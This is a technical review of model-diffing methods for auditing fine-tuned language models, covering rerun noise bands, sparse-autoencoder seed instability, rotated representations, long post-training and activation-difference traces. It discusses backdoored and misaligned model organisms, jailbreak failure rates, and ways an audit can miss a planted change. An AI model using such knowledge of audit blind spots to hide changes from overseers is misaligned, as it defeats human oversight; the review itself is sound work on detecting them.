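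Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on function-calling prompts but distance on general text, so their results don't show that RL changes behaviour without changing the model's internals much. When they built the graphs from function-calling prompts, the band was about 25 times as wide and even SFT fell inside it, so that test couldn't have detected an effect of the relevant size. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a modified reward. These differences probably widened their band and made it easier to fall inside.

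A band can also hide a change that every run shares. Suppose chance moves each run one unit from the base, each in its own direction at right angles to the others. The runs then lie √2 ≈ 1.41 units apart. Now suppose training also moves every run 0.9 units in the same direction, at right angles to all the chance movements. Each run is now √(0.9² + 1²) ≈ 1.35 units from the base. That is less than 1.41, so no run falls outside the band even though all of them made the same change. Edge-Jaccard distance doesn't follow this geometry exactly, but Chen and colleagues give the same warning and treat results inside the band as non-detections.

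### What k reruns can certify

The original SFT run lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. The standard deviation comes from six distances between only four runs, and distances that share a run aren't independent, so 17.8 can't be read as an ordinary z-score, which would all but rule out chance.

Chen and colleagues instead derive a bound from a weak assumption. If training does nothing beyond what a rerun does, the base behaves like one more run, and the k + 1 checkpoints are interchangeable. A checkpoint is the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. If all k runs are outside the band, the base is the odd one out.

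At most one checkpoint can be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third checkpoint G. Because A is the odd one out, D(A, G) must be larger than D(C, G). Because C is, D(C, G) must be larger than D(A, G). Both can't be true. Since the checkpoints are interchangeable, each has the same probability of being the odd one out, and these k + 1 probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So

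p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With k = 4 there are five checkpoints, and the base would be the odd one out by chance at most one time in five. Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 0.20, even if the base is a thousand times further from the reruns than they are from one another. The six distances between the reruns don't lower this limit. A claim about just one run outside the band is weaker still, because its p-value can't be below 1/k, or 0.25.

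Reaching the conventional threshold of p = 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all farther from the base model than from one another. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT reruns on Qwen. The reruns were 0.0571 to 0.0635 from the base and at most 0.0390 from one another, which gives p ≤ 1/21. This bound treats the base as just another run, which isn't literally true because every run starts from it.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the ranges completely, so p ≤ 2/70 = 1/35. With three runs in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports for its own comparison. The SFT and DPO result shows only that the two recipes differ. SFT also had ten times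 DPO's learning rate, so the gap may not come from the training objective.

### A signature that was already in the base

Some studies measure a property of the trained model alone and attribute it to training. In the graph of one GRPO run, the top 1% of active layer-22 latents receive 42.9% of the edge weight. Chance doesn't explain this concentration, since the share was only about 33% when Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the edges of the base graph. Someone who saw only the GRPO graph could easily conclude that RL had concentrated the model's processing in a few latents.

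But in the base, which had no RL at all, the share is 42.7%. The two graphs also have 31 of their 32 most heavily connected latents in common. Chen and colleagues therefore use a matched-base control. For any statistic T, they credit training only with

ΔT = T(suspect) − T(base)

measured with the same SAE on the same text. Here ΔT is 0.2 percentage points. The shuffle had tested whether the concentration could be an accident, which has no bearing on whether RL caused it.

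The choice of statistic can also create an apparent effect. In an early draft, concentration seemed to rise steeply with model size, partly because Chen and colleagues had counted the top 1% of the whole dictionary. The larger model's SAE had twice as many latents, so its top 1% included twice as many. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that doesn't depend on dictionary width in this way, is 0.728 for the 1.7B model and 0.719 for the 8B model.

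### A displaced graph is not a changed mechanism

Even the well-established SFT effect is hard to interpret. The SFT model lost 138 edges that the base model and all the GRPO runs kept, and 86 of them led to a single latent that fires on numbers, whitespace and markup. The source latents that lost the most weight fire on boilerplate and function words. A plausible explanation is that SFT taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate.

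Chen and colleagues tested whether the lost edges were causal connections. They removed the source latents' contributions at layer 14 and measured the layer-22 latent. Its strength rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. If SFT had cut the connection, removing the sources should have had less effect in the SFT model than in the base model.

They also ran a larger, preplanned test on 4,816 new passages. They replaced the contributions of source latents found only in the SFT graph with those from another passage. At 10,000 edges, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average (3.5 times by the median) as doing the same to random latents that fire about equally often.

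If SFT had built a new mechanism from these latents, their effect relative to that of the latents found only in the base graph should be larger in the SFT model than in the base model. In graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, it was slightly smaller. In graphs of 2,000 edges, the comparison failed its check because the base-only latents had less effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues stopped using the word "rewiring". The SFT recipe reliably changes which latents are active together, but these experiments don't support a stronger claim.

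The evidence is also narrow. The full set of tests covers only one 1.7B model, one short SFT recipe and general text, so we can infer little from it about long RL runs on large models.

### Dictionaries have seeds too

Chen and colleagues applied the same base-trained SAEs to every checkpoint, so the choice of dictionary can't explain the distances between their runs. They got about the same SFT result, relative to the GRPO band, when they replaced the SAE with random directions. An auditor who trains a new crosscoder or difference SAE for each pair of models must also account for random variation in training the dictionary.

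Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. SAEs that use TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK, varied more than those with an L1 penalty, so using BatchTopK to fix false exclusive latents in crosscoders may make the results less repeatable.

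Smaller dictionaries tend to agree more across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93% match between seeds for an SAE with only 15 latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones contributed little to reconstruction and often fired on word fragments or punctuation.

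Together, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so they aren't pure noise, but each SAE divided that subspace along different axes. If a latent disappears when an auditor retrains the dictionary, the change it described may still be there, spread over several other latents. Comparing the subspaces would be fairer than looking for the same latent.

Using more text does not make up for using too few seeds. For five small SAEs, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.0038 from the choice of seed and 0.0018 from the choice of documents. An auditor also learns less from a second seed if both runs start from the same dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that over 99.5% of latents had their best match at the same position in the dictionary after retraining. Two random starts would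 be very unlikely to produce matching positions, so the runs presumably shared a starting point.

An auditor can predict part of this instability from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six easily computed statistics, such as how often a latent fires. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the team. The classifier worked almost as well on larger models from the same family. It worked somewhat less well on GPT-2, and only after the team rescaled the statistics. The classifier could help an auditor decide which latents to investigate first, but the team tested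 it on ordinary SAEs, not crosscoders.

### What reruns cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that their main experiments took only about 35 GPU-hours because the runs were so short. For a frontier model, adding 19 reruns would take 20 times the compute of the post-training under test. A developer might do this for a brief final stage but is unlikely to do it for a long RL run. Outside auditors usually don't have the data or the training code to try.

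Public models don't provide the missing reruns. Tülu 3, an open 8B model, has a public checkpoint from each stage of post-training, but only one DPO model. Chen and colleagues estimated that two or three more DPO runs would cost more than all their other experiments combined. The closest substitute for a rerun is a pair of RL models trained from the same DPO checkpoint with different algorithms. Even if these were true reruns, the lowest p-value possible with two runs is 1/3.

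Rerunning only a few recipes and applying their spread to the rest saves money. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this for 54 tokenizers, using repeated runs of only five. The method works if the recipes are about equally noisy, but Chen and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that they are. With the same examples, steps and learning rate, reruns of full-parameter SFT were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far as reruns of LoRA. The difference between two full-parameter reruns would therefore look like a large effect of training if it were judged against the LoRA spread.

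Kassem and colleagues used Delta-Crosscoder to compare a model with an identical copy. This comparison takes very little work, but it can't measure training noise because there is none between identical copies. A matched-prompt control does include another training run, since it is trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model but with normal answers. However, a single control model can't show how much reruns vary.

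The content of a diff can also be evidence. A new seed could plausibly move a few hundred edges, but it is unlikely to make ADL return words about baking unless some of the training data was about baking. Rerun noise is therefore a bigger problem for claims about how much a model changed than for claims about what it learned, at least when the auditor can check the diff's content against the training data. Chen and colleagues say that crosscoder latents and ADL's readouts could also be scored against a rerun band, but they haven't done this.

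A change inside the band can still matter, because users get one particular model, including any weakness peculiar to its pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, and 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds but the same data. If an auditor compares two separately pretrained models, a band made only from post-training reruns would therefore be too narrow, and a proper one would require repeating pretraining as well.

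## What does heavy post-training do to the representations a diff relies on?

Most of the fine-tunes described so far were short. Chen and colleagues trained their RL models for at most 300 steps, and they say their results don't cover long, large-scale RL runs on mathematics. Longer training can spoil a diff in three ways. It can rotate the direction in which a model encodes a concept, so that subtraction shows a change even though the meaning is the same. It can move activations away from anything a dictionary trained on the base model can reconstruct. It can also add so many unrelated changes that the auditor misses the one that matters.

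### When a concept's direction rotates

The earlier example of swapped weather and money coordinates was an extreme case, and a partial rotation is more plausible. Suppose post-training turns the toy model's bee and weather coordinates by 30 degrees within their common plane, and everything downstream turns to match, so the outputs stay identical. On a passage about bees, the reference holds (1, 0, 0) and the suspect holds (0.87, 0.5, 0). Subtracting gives (−0.13, 0.5, 0). In general, rotating a vector by an angle θ leaves a difference of length

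‖h_S − h_R‖ = 2 sin(θ/2) · ‖h_R‖

which for 30 degrees is 0.52 of the original length. The model has learned nothing, but the difference is half as long as the concept itself, and the logit lens gives its highest score to "rain".

Averaging over many texts doesn't remove the error. If a matrix R rotates every activation, the ADL vector is (R − I) times the average activation, where I is the identity matrix. This is zero only if the average has no component in the rotated plane. In the toy, where half of ordinary text is about bees, a one-degree rotation gives an ADL vector about 0.009 long, compared with 0.006 for the faintest real change in the earlier example.

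The usual measure of rotation is the cosine similarity between a concept's directions in the two models, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Even a value near 1 can leave a sizable difference between the vectors. If they have equal length, a cosine of 0.99 leaves a difference 14% as long as either one.

To compute this cosine, an auditor has to find the same concept in both models. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) do this without a dictionary. They collect examples of a concept, such as a unit of measurement in school mathematics problems, scale each example's activation to length 1 and average the results to get the concept's axis. The concept's rotation between two checkpoints is one minus the cosine between its axes. They report that RL changed a small subset of concepts at particular layers and left most nearly unchanged, while pretraining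 CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, restructured the whole network.

This is some evidence that RL rotates few concepts, but the axis also contains whatever all activations have in common. Suppose every activation has a common component of length 10 and the concept adds a component of length 1. If the concept's component rotates by 30 degrees, the whole vector turns by only about 3 degrees. To validate the axes, Tang and colleagues fitted a region around each one and tested it on equal numbers of examples and non-examples. For mathematics concepts in a 1.5B Qwen model, only about 61% of what fell inside the region were examples, compared with 50% by chance, so much of the axis may describe the text in general.

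Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole representation. Each row of a matrix H is a model's activation on one passage, minus the average activation. HHᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, which measures how similarly the model represents the two passages. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' HHᵀ matrices. Rotating the whole space changes H to HR but leaves HHᵀ unchanged, because HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ, so CKA would be exactly 1 in the toy example. A CKA near 1 alongside a large activation difference is a reason to suspect rotation, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a change on a few rare passages barely affects CKA.

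An auditor could also try to undo the rotation before subtracting, by fitting a matrix A and a constant b so that A h_R + b predicts h_S as well as possible. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that maps of this kind can carry SAEs between models of different sizes with little compute. In the toy example, A would be the 30-degree rotation and the subtraction would leave nothing. But b absorbs any uniform shift between the models, which is the signal ADL relies on. A flexible enough map would also remove real changes along with the false ones the rotation creates.

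### When the base's dictionary stops fitting

Auditors usually measure how well an SAE fits by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time.

Suppose the bee direction, a unit vector, rotates by 30 degrees towards a direction that the base never used. The base's bee latent can then capture only a component of length 0.87. The missing component has length 0.5, which is a quarter of the vector's squared length, so the auditor can tell from the higher error that something has changed. But if the rotation is towards weather, the SAE reconstructs the vector with zero error, as 0.87 of bees and 0.5 of weather. The auditor then mistakenly concludes that the model now represents weather on pages about hives. A low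 FVU therefore doesn't prove that the latents have kept their meanings.

SAEs trained on a base model usually still fit its chat version. The first version of Gemma 2B is an exception, and its chat model's weights are unusually far from the base's. Chen and colleagues found that an SAE trained on Qwen3-1.7B reconstructed their SFT and GRPO checkpoints as well as it reconstructed the base, although those training runs were brief.

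*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on documents from the pretraining distribution at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It then applied this SAE to chat conversations in post-trained versions of GPT-4o, and the persona features in its title are latents from this SAE. A base-trained SAE can therefore remain useful after a good deal of post-training. It is most likely to work when post-training strengthens a concept the base model already had, because it has no latent for a concept that post-training created.

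Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how useful a dictionary will be. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on base models with SAEs trained on fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower error on average and used fewer latents per example, but the base models' SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

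### When one change disappears among many

Even if nothing rotates and the dictionary fits, a small change can become hard to find. Suppose the beekeeping fine-tune, with its singular value of 2, is one short stage in a long post-training run, and other stages add five directions with singular values between 3 and 6. The bee direction is as strong as before, but it now ranks sixth, and Petrowitsch and colleagues decode only four. If the new directions overlap with it, the decomposition also blends them, and there may no longer be a single direction about bees.

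ADL has only one vector per token position, so it adds all the changes together. In Diff Mining, tokens from other topics fill the ranking. A crosscoder must divide its latents among more differences, and rare differences are the least likely to get one.

| Method | A concept's direction rotates | The base's dictionary stops fitting | Unrelated changes accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | Reports a change | Needs no dictionary | Mixes them into one average |
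| Weight difference | Reports a change | Needs no dictionary | Ranks the small change lower |
| Diff Mining | Reports nothing if token scores stay the same | Needs no dictionary | Ranks the small change lower |
| Base-trained SAE | May name the wrong concept | Fails | Can still show the change if a latent covers it |
| Difference SAE | Reports a change | Learns a new dictionary | May give the small change no latent |
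| Crosscoder | Can score the concept as shared | Learns a new dictionary | May give the small change no latent |

The crosscoder handles rotation best because it keeps a separate direction for each model. After the 30-degree turn, a single bee latent has directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.87, 0.5, 0). These are equally long, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the auditor correctly reads the concept as shared. But the original L1 penalty would be just as low for two separate latents, one for each model, so BatchTopK is the safer choice here too.

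### SFT and RL from the same base

How much post-training changes a model depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, making one pass through the data. The SFT models learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The RL models generated their own solutions and were trained using GRPO, with rewards for correct final answers.

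They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each model and its base, using 400 million tokens, and scored each latent by

N = ‖d_S‖₁ / (‖d_R‖₁ + ‖d_S‖₁)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's coordinates. The score is 0.5 for a latent that both models use equally. At 0.8 the suspect's direction is four times as long as the reference's, which would be about 0.875 on the relative decoder norm, just below Minder and colleagues' cutoff for an exclusive latent.

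Most latents were near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced a substantial number above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller group near 0 that only the base used. RL produced few at either end. Shi and colleagues present these results as histograms, without counts. The 7B crosscoders had more extreme latents than the 4B ones, and the contrast between SFT and RL held for Llama 3.1 8B. It also held when the researchers trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, which avoids matching latents between separate dictionaries.

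The models' behaviour fits this picture. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 40.0% to 69.2% after SFT and to 71.4% after RL. Its score on everyday-knowledge questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. SFT apparently changed a lot that was unrelated to mathematics.

It's less clear that the training objective is responsible. SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's. The SFT models were also distilled, since they learned from a teacher's outputs. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. This text probably resembles the SFT models' training data more than anything the RL models wrote, so it would bring out more of what SFT had taught.

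The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make a concept that was only strengthened look exclusive to one model. SFT might therefore have produced many new concepts or mostly strengthened old ones. Shi and colleagues don't report results from Latent Scaling or a BatchTopK version, either of which could help distinguish the two possibilities.

Their results on timing are weaker. They saved five checkpoints of each run, trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint and its base, and compared the 50 highest-scoring latents. For SFT, many of the same latents stayed in the top 50 throughout. For RL, adjacent checkpoints shared almost none of them until late in training. They conclude that SFT settles early while RL keeps reorganising the model.

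But the paper also says, correctly, that latents with the same number in two independently trained crosscoders need not correspond, and it doesn't explain how the team matched latents across checkpoints. If the crosscoders shared a starting point, latents with the same number might still correspond. Even then, small random differences in crosscoder training could change which latents rank in the top 50 and look like constant turnover, because RL left few latents with extreme scores and its top 50 would include many with quite ordinary ones.

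Shi and colleagues also tested whether RL had strengthened concepts the base already had. They found 50 latents in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active after RL on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. On a four-option science test, turning these latents up in the 4B base made it answer 36.3% of such questions correctly. That is only slightly better than chance. The base had originally answered all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that made it switch to another option at random would be right a third of the time. The gain was larger on some other tests, up to 55.6%, but the paper reports no comparison with random latents.

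### What happens in longer runs

The Tülu 3 models show roughly how far a full post-training pipeline moves a model. Chen and colleagues measured each stage with the same kind of co-activation graph as before, using SAEs trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. SFT moved the graph by 0.331, and DPO then moved it by 0.204. The final RL stage moved it by 0.042 with PPO and 0.094 with GRPO. Tülu's SFT stage moved the graph roughly seven times as far as their own small SFT recipe, which had moved it by only about 0.045 from the same base.

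The RL figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary across repeated runs. The PPO and GRPO models are 0.097 apart, which is about as far as the GRPO model is from the model they both started from. RL seems to be the smallest step in this pipeline, but its size might be due more to chance than to the reward.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a single RL run more closely. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on mathematics for 600 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50, and then trained one SAE on activations pooled from the base and all the later checkpoints. A latent therefore has the same direction at every step, and its drift is the change in its average strength:

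Δ_f = ā_f(600) − ā_f(0)

Only about ten latents changed substantially. Those that grew fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those that shrank fired on the things and units in the problem. Drift was greatest near the output, reaching 0.060 at layer 27 compared with 0.013 at layer 6. These absolute values are hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere reports drifts of up to 0.81 for single latents. The set of active latents changed gradually, and by the end its overlap with the base model's set was 0.716.

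Most of this seems to be about format. The reward required the model to put its answer in a particular wrapper. Adding the strengthened directions to the base model raised the share of answers in a valid wrapper from 9% to 60%, slightly above the trained model's 53%. Ignoring the wrapper, the share of correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, well within the margin of error.

Du and colleagues conclude that RL causes little drift, but their measurements miss a lot. The SAE left more than half of the variance unexplained throughout (FVU was 0.521 on the base model and 0.539 at the end). The small rise is weak evidence that a base-trained SAE would still fit, because this one was trained on the later checkpoints. The SAE's directions are also fixed, so a concept whose direction rotates appears as one latent weakening while another strengthens, which looks the same as a change of emphasis.

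The length of the run matters too. Accuracy levelled off partly because the learning rate was falling towards zero. When the team continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and almost all answers were in a valid wrapper. They report accuracy for this longer run but not drift, so it is unclear whether the better reasoning came with larger changes inside the model. Du and colleagues cite some behavioural studies in which RL only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, and others in which prolonged RL lets it solve new kinds of problems. If the second group is right, results from short RL runs may understate the drift in long ones.

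None of these experiments measures how the accuracy of a diff depends on training length. To do that, researchers would have to plant a known change in a model, continue post-training for very different lengths of time, and record how often each method still recovers the change. Chen and colleagues come closest by comparing DPO at 12, 29 and 60 steps, but this covers only a fivefold range and measures distance from the base, not whether a diff identifies the right change. Within one of their GRPO runs, the distance didn't grow between steps 100 and 300 either. Extrapolating from these results to runs of many thousands of steps would be a mistake.

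### Comparing successive checkpoints

The main remedy for long training is for the auditor to compare each saved checkpoint with the next, instead of comparing only the base and final models.

Suppose post-training has ten stages, and each adds an unrelated change of length 1 at right angles to all the others. One stage also adds the change the auditor is looking for, which has length 1 too. The unrelated changes have a combined length of √10, or about 3.2, in a diff of all ten stages, compared with 1 in a diff of that stage alone. If the unrelated changes all pointed the same way, their combined length would be 10, and diffing each stage separately would help even more.

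Splitting the diff by stage makes a change harder to detect if it builds up slowly. If it is spread evenly over the ten stages, it adds only 0.1 to each, against an unrelated change of 1. The full diff would show it about three times as clearly, with a change of 1 against an unrelated change of 3.2. An auditor who doesn't know when a behaviour arose therefore has reason to run both the full diff and the stage-by-stage diffs.

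Splitting also makes a rotating concept easier to follow, because at each step the auditor can match it to a direction that has hardly moved. If the concept's direction turns by 30 degrees over ten equal steps, the cosine similarity between its first and last directions is 0.87, but between neighbouring directions it is 0.999.

The drawback is that mistakes accumulate. If an auditor matches a latent correctly 95% of the time at each step, the chance of following it correctly through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. False discoveries also add up. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder produced 13 false exclusive latents for Llama 3.1 8B, so ten diffs of that quality would produce 130. Each stage would also need its own rerun band. Plain subtraction avoids the matching problem, because on fixed text the ten activation differences add up exactly to the difference between the first and last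 models. But each difference still includes any rotation that occurred in its stage.

One way to keep latents comparable across checkpoints is the stage-wise diffing of Bricken and colleagues, in which each latent can be traced to one in the earlier SAE. An auditor could repeat the procedure at every checkpoint. Du and colleagues object that such a chain of SAEs requires careful training at every checkpoint and is poorly suited to detecting new concepts, because each dictionary inherits from the last. For example, a new concept could take over an old concept's latent. The auditor would see a familiar latent whose direction had moved, and might mistake the new concept for a rotated version of the old one.

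Du and colleagues' solution, a single SAE for all checkpoints, prevents that error but can miss late changes. A concept that exists only at the last of 13 checkpoints can occur in at most a thirteenth of the training data. The SAE is therefore less likely to learn a latent for it, even if the final model uses the concept often.

A crosscoder can also take in more than two models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes one for models that learn a series of tasks, with a single code for all of them and a separate direction for each latent in each model. An auditor can follow a concept by comparing its direction before and after each task, so this design handles gradual rotation well. However, its sparsity penalty is the L1 version, summed over all the models:

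λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_t ‖d_i,t‖

Suppose a concept keeps a direction of length 1 through ten checkpoints. One latent covering all ten has a penalty of 10λ when it fires with strength 1. Two latents, one for the first five checkpoints and one for the last five, have penalties of 5λ each. The total is the same, so training doesn't favor either solution, and a concept that never changed can look like one that vanished halfway through and another that replaced it. This is another case of latent decoupling, and each extra checkpoint adds a point where it can occur. BatchTopK should discourage the split, as it does for two models.

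Auditors can limit these errors by using fewer checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for pretraining, which provides many checkpoints. The researchers first plot accuracy on a task, and the correlation between checkpoints' middle-layer activations, over the course of training. They train crosscoders only between checkpoints on either side of important transitions, then sort latents into those that emerge, persist or disappear, using each latent's effect on the task as well as the lengths of its directions. The same approach could work for post-training, but a backdoor could easily affect neither the chosen task nor the overall correlation, in which case it wouldn't influence which checkpoints auditors compare.

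Developers are in the best position to compare checkpoints, since they have every one and can easily save more. Outside auditors often have only the final model or one checkpoint per stage. Developers have also begun to examine their models' internals before release. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model's safety evaluations were the first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A system card that compared early and late post-training checkpoints could show outsiders when a behaviour arose, which they usually can't work out from the released model.

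## Why does broad training leave weaker traces than narrow training?

When all the training examples are about one topic, a model can lower its loss by favouring that topic everywhere, even on unrelated text. Varied examples don't reward any single bias, so a diff on ordinary text has much less to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* proposes this explanation for its own results, in which ADL worked very well on models trained on one topic but found next to nothing in models that had been through ordinary chat tuning.

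### What an agent could learn from the traces

The ADL team, led by Julian Minder, tested 33 model organisms built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six gave hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

For each organism, Patchscope turned the average activation differences on unrelated web text into lists of 20 tokens. At the most informative of the first five positions, 20% to 80% of these tokens were related to the fine-tune, depending on the model and the type of organism. Later positions, up to the 128th token, were generally less informative.

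A researcher who already knows the answer can easily find meaning in a list of tokens, so the team gave the results to an agent, GPT-5, that hadn't been told the answer. The agent received the top tokens from Patchscope and the logit lens, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 unrelated prompts. It could then send up to five prompts of its own to both the organism and the reference. Another model graded its final description from 1 to 5. For a false fact, a 2 meant that the agent had identified the general topic. A 4 required it to state about a quarter of the specific claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

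The competing agents had no diff. They saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, and the best of them could send 50 more prompts. The team also repeated the test with GPT-5-chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason before answering.

| Agent | GPT-5, grade 2 or more | GPT-5, grade 4 or more | GPT-5-chat, grade 2 or more | GPT-5-chat, grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
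| ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| No diff, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

ADL's advantage on broad topics is large and holds for both agents. The paper's claim that ADL makes an agent over 30 times better at details is less well supported. The 1% can't be a share of the 33 organisms, as the other figures seem to be, because one organism would already be 3%. GPT-5-chat's surprisingly good results with ADL come from a single run, while GPT-5's grades are averages over five runs, which seldom reach 4 unless most of the runs do.

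An agent can also earn a grade of 2 without finding what matters for safety. One did so by working out that an organism had been trained on medical text, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the ADL results, GPT-5 reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six organisms trained on bad advice. ADL was least necessary for the secret-word organisms, because questioning them was enough to reveal that they were playing a guessing game.

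### A push that is always on

The beekeeping example shows why a constant push could pay off. Suppose the model predicts beekeeping text best when it adds 1 to its bee coordinate, and predicts everything else best when it adds 0. If a fraction p of the training text is about bees, and the model has to add the same amount b everywhere, its loss is

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

which is lowest at b = p. When all the documents are about bees, b is 1. The model then adds the full push to a passage about loans as well, because no such passage ever came up in training to discourage it. ADL averages over exactly this kind of unrelated passage.

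Now suppose the training data cover 100 equally common topics, each with its own direction at right angles to the rest. The best constant push is 0.01 towards each topic, so the combined vector is only 0.1 long. Because it points equally towards all 100, no word would stand out in a list of top tokens.

The ADL team tested this account by removing the push. They ran the reference and the suspect on the same text, and replaced the suspect's activation with

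h̃_S = P h_R + (I − P) h_S, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component of a vector along δ, the average activation difference. In the toy model, replacing the suspect's component along δ with the reference's changes the bee coordinate but not the weather or money coordinates. If the push along δ is a form of overfitting, removing it should make the suspect worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

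The team ran the test on three false facts in each of three small models. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. On ordinary pretraining text, predictions improved for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as the account implies, but got slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B.

Representation drift makes Gemma's result hard to interpret. As a control, the team also replaced activations along 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. This barely affected the other two models but noticeably harmed Gemma. The team attributes the harm to fine-tuning having moved Gemma's representations a long way. If the base and fine-tuned models no longer use their coordinates in the same way, copying any coordinate from one to the other does damage, which can hide the benefit of removing the push. On the fine-tuning documents,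 the effect was still much larger than the control's, so half of the test holds for Gemma too.

This is good evidence that the direction ADL finds helps a model predict its narrow training data, but weaker evidence about why training produces that direction. The team says the mechanism remains unclear.

### Adding unrelated text

If narrow data cause the push, adding other data should weaken it. The ADL team kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest amount made the traces much harder to read. At 1:1, no agent's average grade was above 2. At 1:2, steered text was hardly more similar to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered text. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, a few relevant tokens remained at every ratio.

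The traces weaken faster than the formula above predicts. At 1:0.1 the best constant push would still be 0.91, yet the traces in Llama 3.2 1B had already fallen to the baseline level. A likely reason is that the push doesn't have to be constant. Once the training data include some unrelated text, the model can fit the data better by adding the push only on beekeeping text. ADL would then find little on unrelated text, even if the model had learned everything in the documents.

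But the models also learned the false facts somewhat less well. The team measured belief in these facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more plausible. Belief fell as the share of web text rose, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces may have faded partly because it learned less. Belief fell much less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the belief.

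The trace and the behaviour are easier to tell apart in the organisms trained on bad advice. When the team mixed ordinary chat data into their training, the traces weakened but the models stayed misaligned. How often they gave misaligned answers depended far more on whether the bad advice was about finance, medicine or sports than on the mixing. An agent with ADL still did better on these mixed organisms than the best agent without it, though by a smaller margin than before.

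The team repeated the projection test on the 1:2 false-fact models. Removing the push harmed predictions on the false-fact documents about half as much as it had in the unmixed models. The 1:2 models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have made replacing activations more disruptive, so the push probably did get weaker.

Other changes to training did less to weaken the traces. Updating all the weights instead of training small adapters made the traces slightly stronger. Blocking the five ADL directions during fine-tuning weakened the traces only modestly.

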